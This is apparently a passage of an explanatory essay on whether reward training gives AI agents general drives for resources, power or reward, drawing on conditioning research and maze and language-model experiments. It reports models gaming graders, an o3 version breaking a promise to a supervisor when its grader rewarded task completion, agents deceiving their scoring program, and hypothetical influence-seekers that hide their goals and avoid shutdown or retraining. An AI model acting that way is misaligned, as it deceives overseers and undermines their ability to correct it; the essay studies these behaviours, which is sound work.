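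Critics of the essay reply that developers may leave more of the design to automated search, as they have often done before. A network could then learn its own way of learning, and the process that produced it would look more like evolution. Another reply is that even if evolution is a poor guide to how people will build AGI, it may still be a good guide to how a trained system can end up with goals that differ from what its training rewarded.

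### The case for evolution

Yudkowsky and Soares compare gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network's weights, with natural selection. Selection favoured ancestors who found enough energy to survive and reproduce, and it left people with a taste for sweetness that a calorie-free sweetener can satisfy. They take this as a warning that an AI may develop strange goals, not as a sign that it would want resources for their own sake. So the comparison with evolution doesn't necessarily support a prediction of broad final goals.

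Training most resembles evolution when an agent trains over many separate episodes and starts each one with an empty memory. Suppose it has to find its way through thousands of different mazes, one per episode. During an episode it can remember where the walls are, even though its weights stay the same. It forgets that maze when the episode ends, and training changes the weights in ways that help across mazes. The weights then correspond to genes, and each episode to a life. An attachment to one corner of one maze would barely raise the agent's average score, while a habit of looking around before moving would help in nearly every maze.

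In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope rejects a related argument about abilities rather than motives. Some people argue that evolution produced human minds, which then improved far faster than evolution could have improved them, and that gradient descent will likewise produce something inside a network that outpaces its training. This argument also compares training to evolution and what happens inside the trained network to a lifetime.

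Training by reward has features of both processes:

| | Evolution | Learning in one lifetime | Training a network by reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Genes | Connections in the brain | Weights |
| Range of experience | Many lives in many places | One life | Many episodes, often with the same software |
| Feedback | Survival and reproduction | Rewards and punishments as they happen | Scores that help determine how each weight changes |
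| Room for particular attachments | Little | Plenty | Plenty |

Training a network combines results from many episodes, as evolution does. But a network, like a brain and unlike a genome, has plenty of room to store attachments to particular cues. If a green tick appears in every episode, more episodes won't by themselves remove the network's attraction to it.

Byrnes and the people who compare training with evolution are also partly discussing different kinds of agents. Byrnes's agents never stop learning. An agent whose weights stay fixed after training is closer to the maze example, although its training may still have given it local attachments.

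### Inborn responses and individual differences

Rats probably find a lever more attractive than a tone partly because of their inborn ways of feeding. A network that repairs programs doesn't feed, so we have less reason to expect it to form the particular attachments seen in rats. This difference doesn't make general wants more likely, because the network also lacks hunger, thirst and any inherited curiosity. Its design and earlier training may make other things stand out, and we can't predict those from a rat's feeding habits.

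Inborn needs can also redirect learned wants. In *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats*, Byrnes argued that an algorithm that learns about its rewards only from past experience could not do what the rats in the salt experiment did. He has since said that the essay contains many mistakes, but this point follows from the experiment, because the rats had never tasted salt while craving it. An agent without such needs might change its wants more slowly. An attachment, whether to green ticks or to computing time, would then be more likely to outlast its usefulness.

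Rats also differ in how strongly they sign-track after the same training. If networks vary as much, two developers using the same reward could produce agents with different wants, which would support the forecast of scattered attachments. But a developer can run thousands of copies of one network, all starting with the same attachment. The copies might compete for the same odd object or work together to get it, and someone who saw only them might mistake a quirk of one training run for a drive that most agents share.

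### Dopamine and policy gradients

In policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE, reward only changes how likely an agent is to repeat its actions. Dopamine appears to do more. In sign-tracking rats, it helps make the lever attractive while the rat is looking at it. *Dopamine in motivational control* (Bromberg-Martin, Matsumoto and Hikosaka, 2010) describes dopamine neurons that also respond to unpleasant or merely alerting events.

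For example, suppose an agent either pecks a disc, with probability p, or waits, with probability 1 − p. A weight θ determines p through p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). When the agent receives a reward of 1, REINFORCE changes θ by α(1 − p) if the agent pecked and by −αp if it waited, where α is the learning rate. With no reward, θ stays the same.

In ordinary sign-tracking, the reward comes whatever the agent does, so the average change is

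p · α(1 − p) + (1 − p) · (−αp) = 0

Training doesn't systematically strengthen or weaken pecking, though chance may push it either way. In the Williams and Williams procedure, pecking cancels the reward, and the average change is

p · 0 + (1 − p) · (−αp) = −αp(1 − p)

This is always negative, so the agent should peck less and less, whereas most of the pigeons kept pecking.

A policy gradient therefore gives less reason to expect attachments that bring no reward, and more reason to expect attachments to things that successful actions involved. Those things could be broadly useful, such as computing time, or specific to one task, such as a green tick that the agent had to produce before it could finish. Useless habits are still possible, because if one set of weights controls pecking in several tasks, reward for pecking in one can sustain the habit in another. The agents Byrnes has in mind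 are more like rats, because their value functions can make the cue itself attractive.

### Learning from human text

Unlike rats in conditioning experiments, language models begin reward training after learning from enormous amounts of text in which people earn money, seek power and try to stay alive. This helps with one of the main difficulties for the view that agents acquire general wants, because a model doesn't have to discover from reward alone that cash, timber and computing time are all resources. People have already written about what they have in common. If reward then strengthens a model's tendency to gather one of them, the tendency could spread to the others more easily than it would in a network trained from scratch.

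Text may also pass on motives that evolution gave people. Rigoli argues that people acquire some of their ends by adopting what they see others pursue, and calls this imitative incentive learning. A language model might pick up something similar from stories about ambitious characters, even if its own training never selected for ambition. But the same text contains warnings against greed and many examples of people who give up power willingly. A model can also predict what a miser will say next without wanting money itself. Human text therefore makes general wants easier to form and restraint easier to learn.

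It also means neither evolution nor a lifetime of reward is a close match for today's language models. Byrnes has said that most of their tendencies come from this early training on text, and in *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* he calls the reinforcement learning that follows a "thin layer". As developers add more reinforcement learning, rewards will have more influence on which of the motives described in the text a model acts on.

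## What each view predicts of trained networks, and what has been observed

Researchers can control everything a network experiences, train hundreds of agents in slightly different ways and then test them in places they have never seen. The three views predict different results:

| | General means wanted for themselves | Scattered local attachments | Planning from odd goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| New environments | Agents with different training seek the same resources | What an agent seeks depends on its own training | Agents seek whatever helps there, even if it is unfamiliar |
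| More varied training | A stronger want for resources | More attachments, unless training separates the cues from reward | Little direct effect |
| A resource with no task to use it on | The agent takes it | The agent ignores it unless it resembles a rewarded cue | The agent takes it only if it expects to use it later |
| Better planning | More skill at getting resources | More skill at getting the same odd things | More seeking of resources, if the goals are lasting |

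Small experiments can test the predictions in the first two columns better than those in the third. Tarsney argued that planning makes power-seeking predictable mainly when an agent has a chance of near-absolute power, which agents in maze experiments do not have.

### Agents that chase coloured shapes

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained small networks to find a target in an eight-by-eight maze. The agent sees the whole maze as a picture and moves one square at a time. It earns 1 for reaching the target and loses 0.1 for each step that doesn't reach it. Each attempt takes place in a new maze. The target is one of 12 combinations of shape (cross, plus, diamond or ring) and colour (red, blue or black).

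The researchers first trained one agent on each target. They then trained a separate copy of each agent further on each of the eight red or black targets, which, with the 12 originals, made 108 agents with different training histories. Each agent then entered mazes that contained two objects, and the researchers recorded which one it reached first. They used 24 objects, including some with a colour or shape that none of the targets had, and ran 100 mazes for each of the 276 possible pairs.

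Training had not taught the agents how to choose between two unfamiliar objects, so their choices might have been erratic. To check, Brown and Young used three-quarters of the pairs to give each object a score for each agent, much as chess ratings score players. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent would prefer in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. This figure covers 298 agents, including another 190 trained with other combinations of targets and worthless objects, and excludes near-ties, in which an agent chose the two objects almost equally often.

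The agents usually responded more to shape than to colour. Crosses had the strongest effect and black had the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls were also black. An agent trained on red crosses went for crosses more than for red objects, while one trained on red diamonds had a strong preference for red and only a weak one for diamonds. As in overshadowing, the agents learned mostly about the more noticeable feature.

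Agents also kept the wants they learned first. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still went for blue things and for diamonds. When the two targets shared a feature, the first round of training interfered with learning in the second. An agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses valued red more after the second round, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained on red crosses alone. Similarly, Kamin's rats learned little about a light when the noise already led them to expect a shock.

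Brown and Young noticed the resemblance and built a model much like the Rescorla-Wagner rule. In its simplest form, an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape. Training raises this sum to a fixed level, and each feature gains in proportion to its strength:

gain of a feature = (its strength / total strength of the target's features) × (fixed level − current value of the target)

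The strengths they estimated were about 8.9 for crosses, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for diamonds. If we set the fixed level to 1, start all values at zero and ignore the smaller effects that features have on one another, the model gives:

| Training | Value of red | Value of diamonds | Value of crosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red crosses only | 0.34 | 0 | 0.66 |
| Red diamonds only | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0 |
| Red diamonds, then red crosses | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.29 |

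The full model, using the same settings for all 298 agents, correctly predicted the preferred object in 79% of pairs, again excluding near-ties. A version given only the last round of training was correct in 72%. A version given both rounds but not their order did almost as well as the full model, so an agent's history mattered a good deal but the order of events added little.

The second view predicts these results. Each agent had coherent wants that depended on which objects had come with reward in its training. But the mazes held no resource that helped an agent reach several kinds of target, so the agents had no chance to acquire a drive for such a resource or to plan how to get one. Agents trained on a wider range of features did pursue more objects, but the model easily explains this, since more features had gained value.

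Another difficulty is that each of these agents came from a single training run, and work on an earlier maze experiment shows that differences between runs can matter. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to find a yellow line and then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour outweighed shape here.

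Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) investigated this preference in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* by training more than 1,000 agents in a simpler version of the maze. A digital picture stores red, green and blue separately, and the agents had learned to find the target using just one of these, which was arbitrary. Repeating the same training with different random numbers sometimes changed an agent's preferences, as Byrnes had suggested could happen. Such wants are hard to predict even for someone who knows the whole course of training.

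### Keys, shields and spare resources

The keys-and-chests experiment by Langosco and colleagues is a closer test of whether agents come to want the means to a reward. The agent gathered more keys than it could use, and it usually picked up every key before opening the remaining chests, which delayed its reward.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, describes a similar case in which agents collected apples for reward and shields for protection against monsters. Some agents trained in episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always around. In longer episodes, the agents often destroyed all the monsters, which made further shields useless. The agents trained in short episodes then collected somewhat fewer shields, but still more than agents trained in episodes of 200 steps.

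In both experiments, agents sought a means beyond the point where it was useful, but the means had almost always been worth having during training. The view that varied training strengthens wants for general means is correct only if those wants survive training that includes cases where the means is useless.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a new version of keys and chests. Most training mazes had three keys and ten chests, and a small share had ten keys and three chests. Under ordinary training, agents still over-collected keys when fewer than about 10% of the training mazes had surplus keys.

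It may have taken so many because over-collecting lowers the average score very little when surplus keys are rare. Suppose scores in each maze range from 0 to 1. If a share α of the mazes has surplus keys, an agent that over-collects loses at most α on average. With one such maze in a thousand, that is at most 0.001, and training may never correct so small a loss. The simple learning rule discussed earlier would eventually correct the agent's values however rare these cases were, but in practice training stops long before that.

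The researchers also tried a method that looks for mazes where the agent's score is furthest below the best possible score and trains the agent on more of them. When a program could calculate the best score exactly, the most flexible version of this method worked well even if only one maze in 100,000 originally had surplus keys. When the method had to estimate the best score from the agent's own attempts, it did worse than ordinary training on this task. The agent seldom did well by chance in mazes with few chests, so the method underestimated how much the agent could improve there.

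This result counts against the first view's prediction about varied training. Variety made the agents better at telling when keys were worth having, as the earlier objection suggested. But collecting too many keys slowed these agents down, so training could correct it. If an agent can take spare computing time without doing worse at its task, even highly varied training may not remove the habit.

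A language model has been tested on a choice of this kind, where a wrong choice carried almost no penalty. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B a series of mazes written out as text and asked it to reach a goal square. The instructions explained what keys and doors were. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key in all 100 runs. When the maze had a key but no door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs. Only about 3% of its moves in the mazes without doors were mistakes, but three-quarters of those mistakes took it towards the key.

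In another maze, two routes to the goal were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key 67% of the time. It reached the goal 71% of the time, compared with 76% in an otherwise identical maze without a key.

The fall from 100% to 17% suggests that the model pursued the key mostly to open the door, as a planner would. The remaining 17% may reflect a learned want, but there are more ordinary explanations. The instructions described keys, which may have suggested that they mattered, and a cautious agent might pick one up in case it needed it. Arghal and colleagues also didn't include an equally conspicuous but useless object, such as a hat, so we can't tell whether the model was drawn to the key because it was useful or because it was the only other object in the maze.

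### How a reward for one style spread goblins

Local habits also turn up in commercial models. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The words appeared mostly in metaphors and became more common in later models.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins to an optional style called "Nerdy". Responses in this style made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the mentions. They averaged about 78 times as many mentions per response as ChatGPT's other responses.

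OpenAI had trained the style with a reward meant only to encourage playful language. When its staff compared answers to the same problems, they found that the reward tended to favour answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets they checked.

As training made the words more common in Nerdy answers, they increased by almost the same proportion in answers without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI also reused some of its models' answers as examples for further training, which could strengthen the habit again. It dropped the Nerdy style in March 2026, but GPT-5.5 was already in training. That model never offered the style, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI eventually added an instruction against them to Codex, its programming tool.

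The goblins fit the second view's prediction that odd details of a reward produce odd behavior. A different reward for playful style might have produced pirates instead. But the attachment also spread to conversations where the reward had never applied, which counts against the idea that a local attachment stays in its own context. An attachment can therefore appear in many contexts without being useful for anything.

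This evidence doesn't show that a model wants to use these words, because OpenAI reports only how often they appeared, not whether a model would give up anything to use them. A fixed habit of speech would explain the figures, and it would give the model no reason to plan.

### Answers about power at different stages of training

If reward across many tasks taught language models to want survival and resources, we might expect signs of these motives to grow during reinforcement learning. We might expect the same if that training only made models better at planning for lasting goals. One study tracked a single model through training to look for such signs.

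Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, tested 16 successive versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open language model. They gave each version the same 76 prompts about situations where an AI might avoid shutdown, copy itself, break into computers or deceive people. In one, the AI is organising a climate conference that sceptics might disrupt, and the prompt asks about steps that humans might not notice. Another language model, GPT-4o, judged whether each answer showed the motive in question. The main results were:

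| Stage of training | Answers showing the motive | Share |
|---|---|---|
| After training on example answers | 19 of 76 | 25.0% |
| After training on pairs of better and worse answers | 29 of 76 | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 35 of 76 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 17 of 76 | 22.4% |
| End of reinforcement learning | 9 of 76 | 11.8% |

Most of the rise in the share from 25% to 46% came before reinforcement learning began, while the model was learning from pairs of answers. After reinforcement learning began, the number rose by only six answers to its peak, which could easily be chance with so few prompts. The later fall was much larger.

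Between the first stage and the last, 13 answers stopped showing the motive and three began to. The paper's abstract gives p values of 0.015 and 0.03 for the decline, while the main text gives 0.009 and 0.02. The mismatch doesn't change the conclusion. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 3 would happen about 2% of the time.

The judging is a bigger problem. Alparslan and colleagues had a second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, score the same answers, and the two models' scores agreed 68.75% of the time on average. Agreement was lowest at the peak (55%) and highest at the end (88%), which might suggest the final result is especially reliable.

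The simplest explanation for the detailed figures, however, is that Gemini gave almost every answer a score near zero. At the first and last stages, the rate of agreement equals the share of answers that GPT-4o cleared, and at most other stages it is the same or very close. The average gap between the two judges' scores also nearly matches GPT-4o's average score throughout. If Gemini did score this way, agreement would rise whenever GPT-4o found fewer suspicious answers, and Gemini's scores would provide no independent evidence that such answers became more or less common.

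The researchers cut off each response at 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words, which may also have affected the result. This model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and reinforcement learning often makes such reasoning longer. Later versions might therefore have reached the limit before they said what they would do, leaving the judge less to object to. The paper doesn't report how many responses reached the limit. Running the test again with a much higher limit would be an easy way to settle this.

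A larger model from the same family showed a similar decline, from 35.5% at the first stage to 22.4% at the last. This makes a fluke less likely, but it doesn't resolve doubts about the judging or about any effect of the limit.

Even if the decline is real, it is only weak evidence against learned drives. The reinforcement learning rewarded answers that a program could check, such as solutions to math problems, and Alparslan and colleagues point out that this gives a model little direct reason to gather resources or protect itself. If no task let the model end up with more or less of a resource, training could not reinforce a link between resources and reward. The prompts also show only what a model writes about an imagined situation, which may differ from what it would do during a real task.

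The result does count against the cruder prediction that reinforcement learning on almost any tasks will steadily make a model more inclined to seek power.

### Wanting the score

Learning theory suggests that a cue should gain a lot of value if it comes just before reward, appears in every task and rarely appears without reward. Computing time is often present without reward, and a green tick may not appear in every task. A high score from whatever grades the agent's work meets all three conditions. An agent that has read about how developers train language models can think about the grader even when it can't see the score.

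Mallen's general motives, described earlier, include a desire for reward itself. In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, he treats this desire as one form of fitness-seeking. He calls a motive fit if training tends to keep it and give it influence over the model's later behavior. A fitness-seeker is an agent that wants this kind of success, or something very close to it, for its own sake.

He expects such motives for much the same reasons as before. Training strengthens a general motive in more kinds of task than it strengthens any part of a kludge, and an agent that seeks reward only as a means to a distant goal may lose that goal through disuse.

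Fitness-seekers can want different things. Some want a high reward for the current task. Others care only about the rewards that follow each action, and would behave like the first kind whenever the only reward comes at the end of a task. A third kind wants its own motives to guide the model after deployment, and would give up reward for that.

The third kind, which Mallen calls an influence-seeker, is the closest to an acquired convergent drive. Every agent has gone through some process that kept certain motives and discarded others, so agents with different tasks could all come to want to be kept by that process. They would want survival and influence even if money or computing time had never earned them reward. Mallen thinks influence-seekers are about as plausible as reward-seekers, but nobody has yet shown that a model is one.

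He proposes a test to distinguish agents that want reward now from influence-seekers. Developers could honestly offer an agent full control over its own training inside a sealed system. An agent that wanted reward now should set its reward to the maximum, even if it knew that the developers would then retrain it. An influence-seeker should refuse, because accepting would expose it. Developers who get rid of every agent that fails such a test may be left with the ones that hide what they want.

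Mallen also doubts that these motives would last in a very capable agent. It isn't clear what "reward" would mean to an agent that controlled the whole reward process. If the agent also had a weak long-term goal, that goal might come to dominate after the agent reflected, since wanting reward now gives it little reason to preserve that desire for the future.

#### Changing what a model believes about its grader

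Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that seeks its grader's approval and one that tries to do what its developers intended will usually act alike. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by changing what the models believe. The researchers trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented articles and other documents. In one set, the grader prefers one way of writing a loop in a program and users prefer another. In the other set, the preferences are reversed. If each copy then writes loops the way its grader prefers, the model puts the grader's preferences above users'.

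The researchers used several versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in its reinforcement learning and before any safety training. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, the later versions sided with the grader more strongly than the earlier ones. The change was much smaller when the documents described a conflict that didn't involve the grader, for example between users and the developer. So the models had become more sensitive to graders in particular, not just more obedient.

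In another test, the model promised a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. The documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty, or the reverse. The models broke their promise this often:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
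| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. The late version was more honest than the early one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and far less honest when it believed the opposite.

As a check, Højmark and colleagues applied their method to a version of GPT-OSS-120B that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. It shifted towards the grader by 86 points on average, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account, adds that a second model, which had learned cheating less thoroughly, shifted much less. It also reports that a late version of o3 answered 4 when a user asked for a random odd number and a stray note in the prompt suggested that the grader rewarded even numbers.

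Other evidence points the same way. OpenAI found that during this kind of training its models reasoned more and more about grading and oversight, both in games and in tests of ability and alignment. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model that came to follow hints about reward over direct instructions during training. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an investigation by METR and Redwood Research in which OpenAI's agents put much of their effort into deceiving the program that scored them.

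These results support one part of the argument from many tasks, since training does seem to favour something its tasks share over many separate cues. But the tasks share a grader, which is far less useful outside training than money is. Agents from different companies may all end up wanting high scores because they were all trained with graders, much as rats from different laboratories end up wanting levers.

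The documents changed the models' behaviour without any new reward for breaking promises, so the late version of o3 was apparently working out which action would score well. In that respect it resembled a goal-tracker more than a sign-tracker, with the score in place of the food. We still don't know whether it wanted the score as an end or as a means, for example to avoid retraining, and Højmark and colleagues say their method can't tell. The late version also had no safety training, and such training might reduce the tendency or teach the model to hide it.

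### Experiments that would separate the views

A small change to Brown and Young's mazes would test the first view more fairly. Each maze would allow the agent only a few steps, but the agent could pick up batteries to get more. Batteries would help one group of agents with a single kind of target and another group with ten kinds. Both groups would use batteries equally often and earn the same total reward, so they would differ only in how many purposes a battery served.

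The agents would then enter mazes with no target, where they could pick up a battery or an equally bright object that had never been useful. If Mill and Skinner were right about breadth, the second group should pursue the battery more persistently than the first. If both groups pursued it equally persistently, the number of purposes would not matter. The researchers could also introduce a new kind of power source and let the agents learn that it gives extra steps. An agent that wanted resources in general should seek it out even where extra steps are useless, while one attached to the look of the old battery should ignore it.

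Researchers would have to repeat each training run with many random seeds, since a single run can produce an odd preference by chance. They should also vary how long it takes to pick up a battery. The results with keys suggest that agents will learn to leave useless batteries alone if fetching them wastes time, but nobody knows what happens when taking one requires no extra time.

For language models, the method of Højmark and colleagues could be applied to resources instead of graders. One copy of a model would learn from documents that unused computing credits carry over to later tasks, and the other would learn that they expire at once. Researchers would then offer both copies more credits than they needed. A model that wanted credits only as a means would take the extra ones if they carried over and leave them if they expired. A model with an acquired drive would tend to take them in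 either case. The researchers could also change the credits' name and appearance, but not their use, to test whether the model was attached to one familiar kind of credit.

Testing versions of the model from several points in training would show whether either tendency grew. Another test would vary how long the same model thinks before it chooses. If more time to think led it to take more of the credits that carried over, but no more of those that expired, that would favour the planning view.

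A similar test could show whether models want the score itself. In the documents, the grader would still give a score, but the score would no longer affect training or anything else. This resembles making a rat's food unpleasant and then seeing whether the rat still presses the lever. A model that had pursued the score as a means to something else should lose interest in it, while one that wanted the score for its own sake should keep trying to please the grader.
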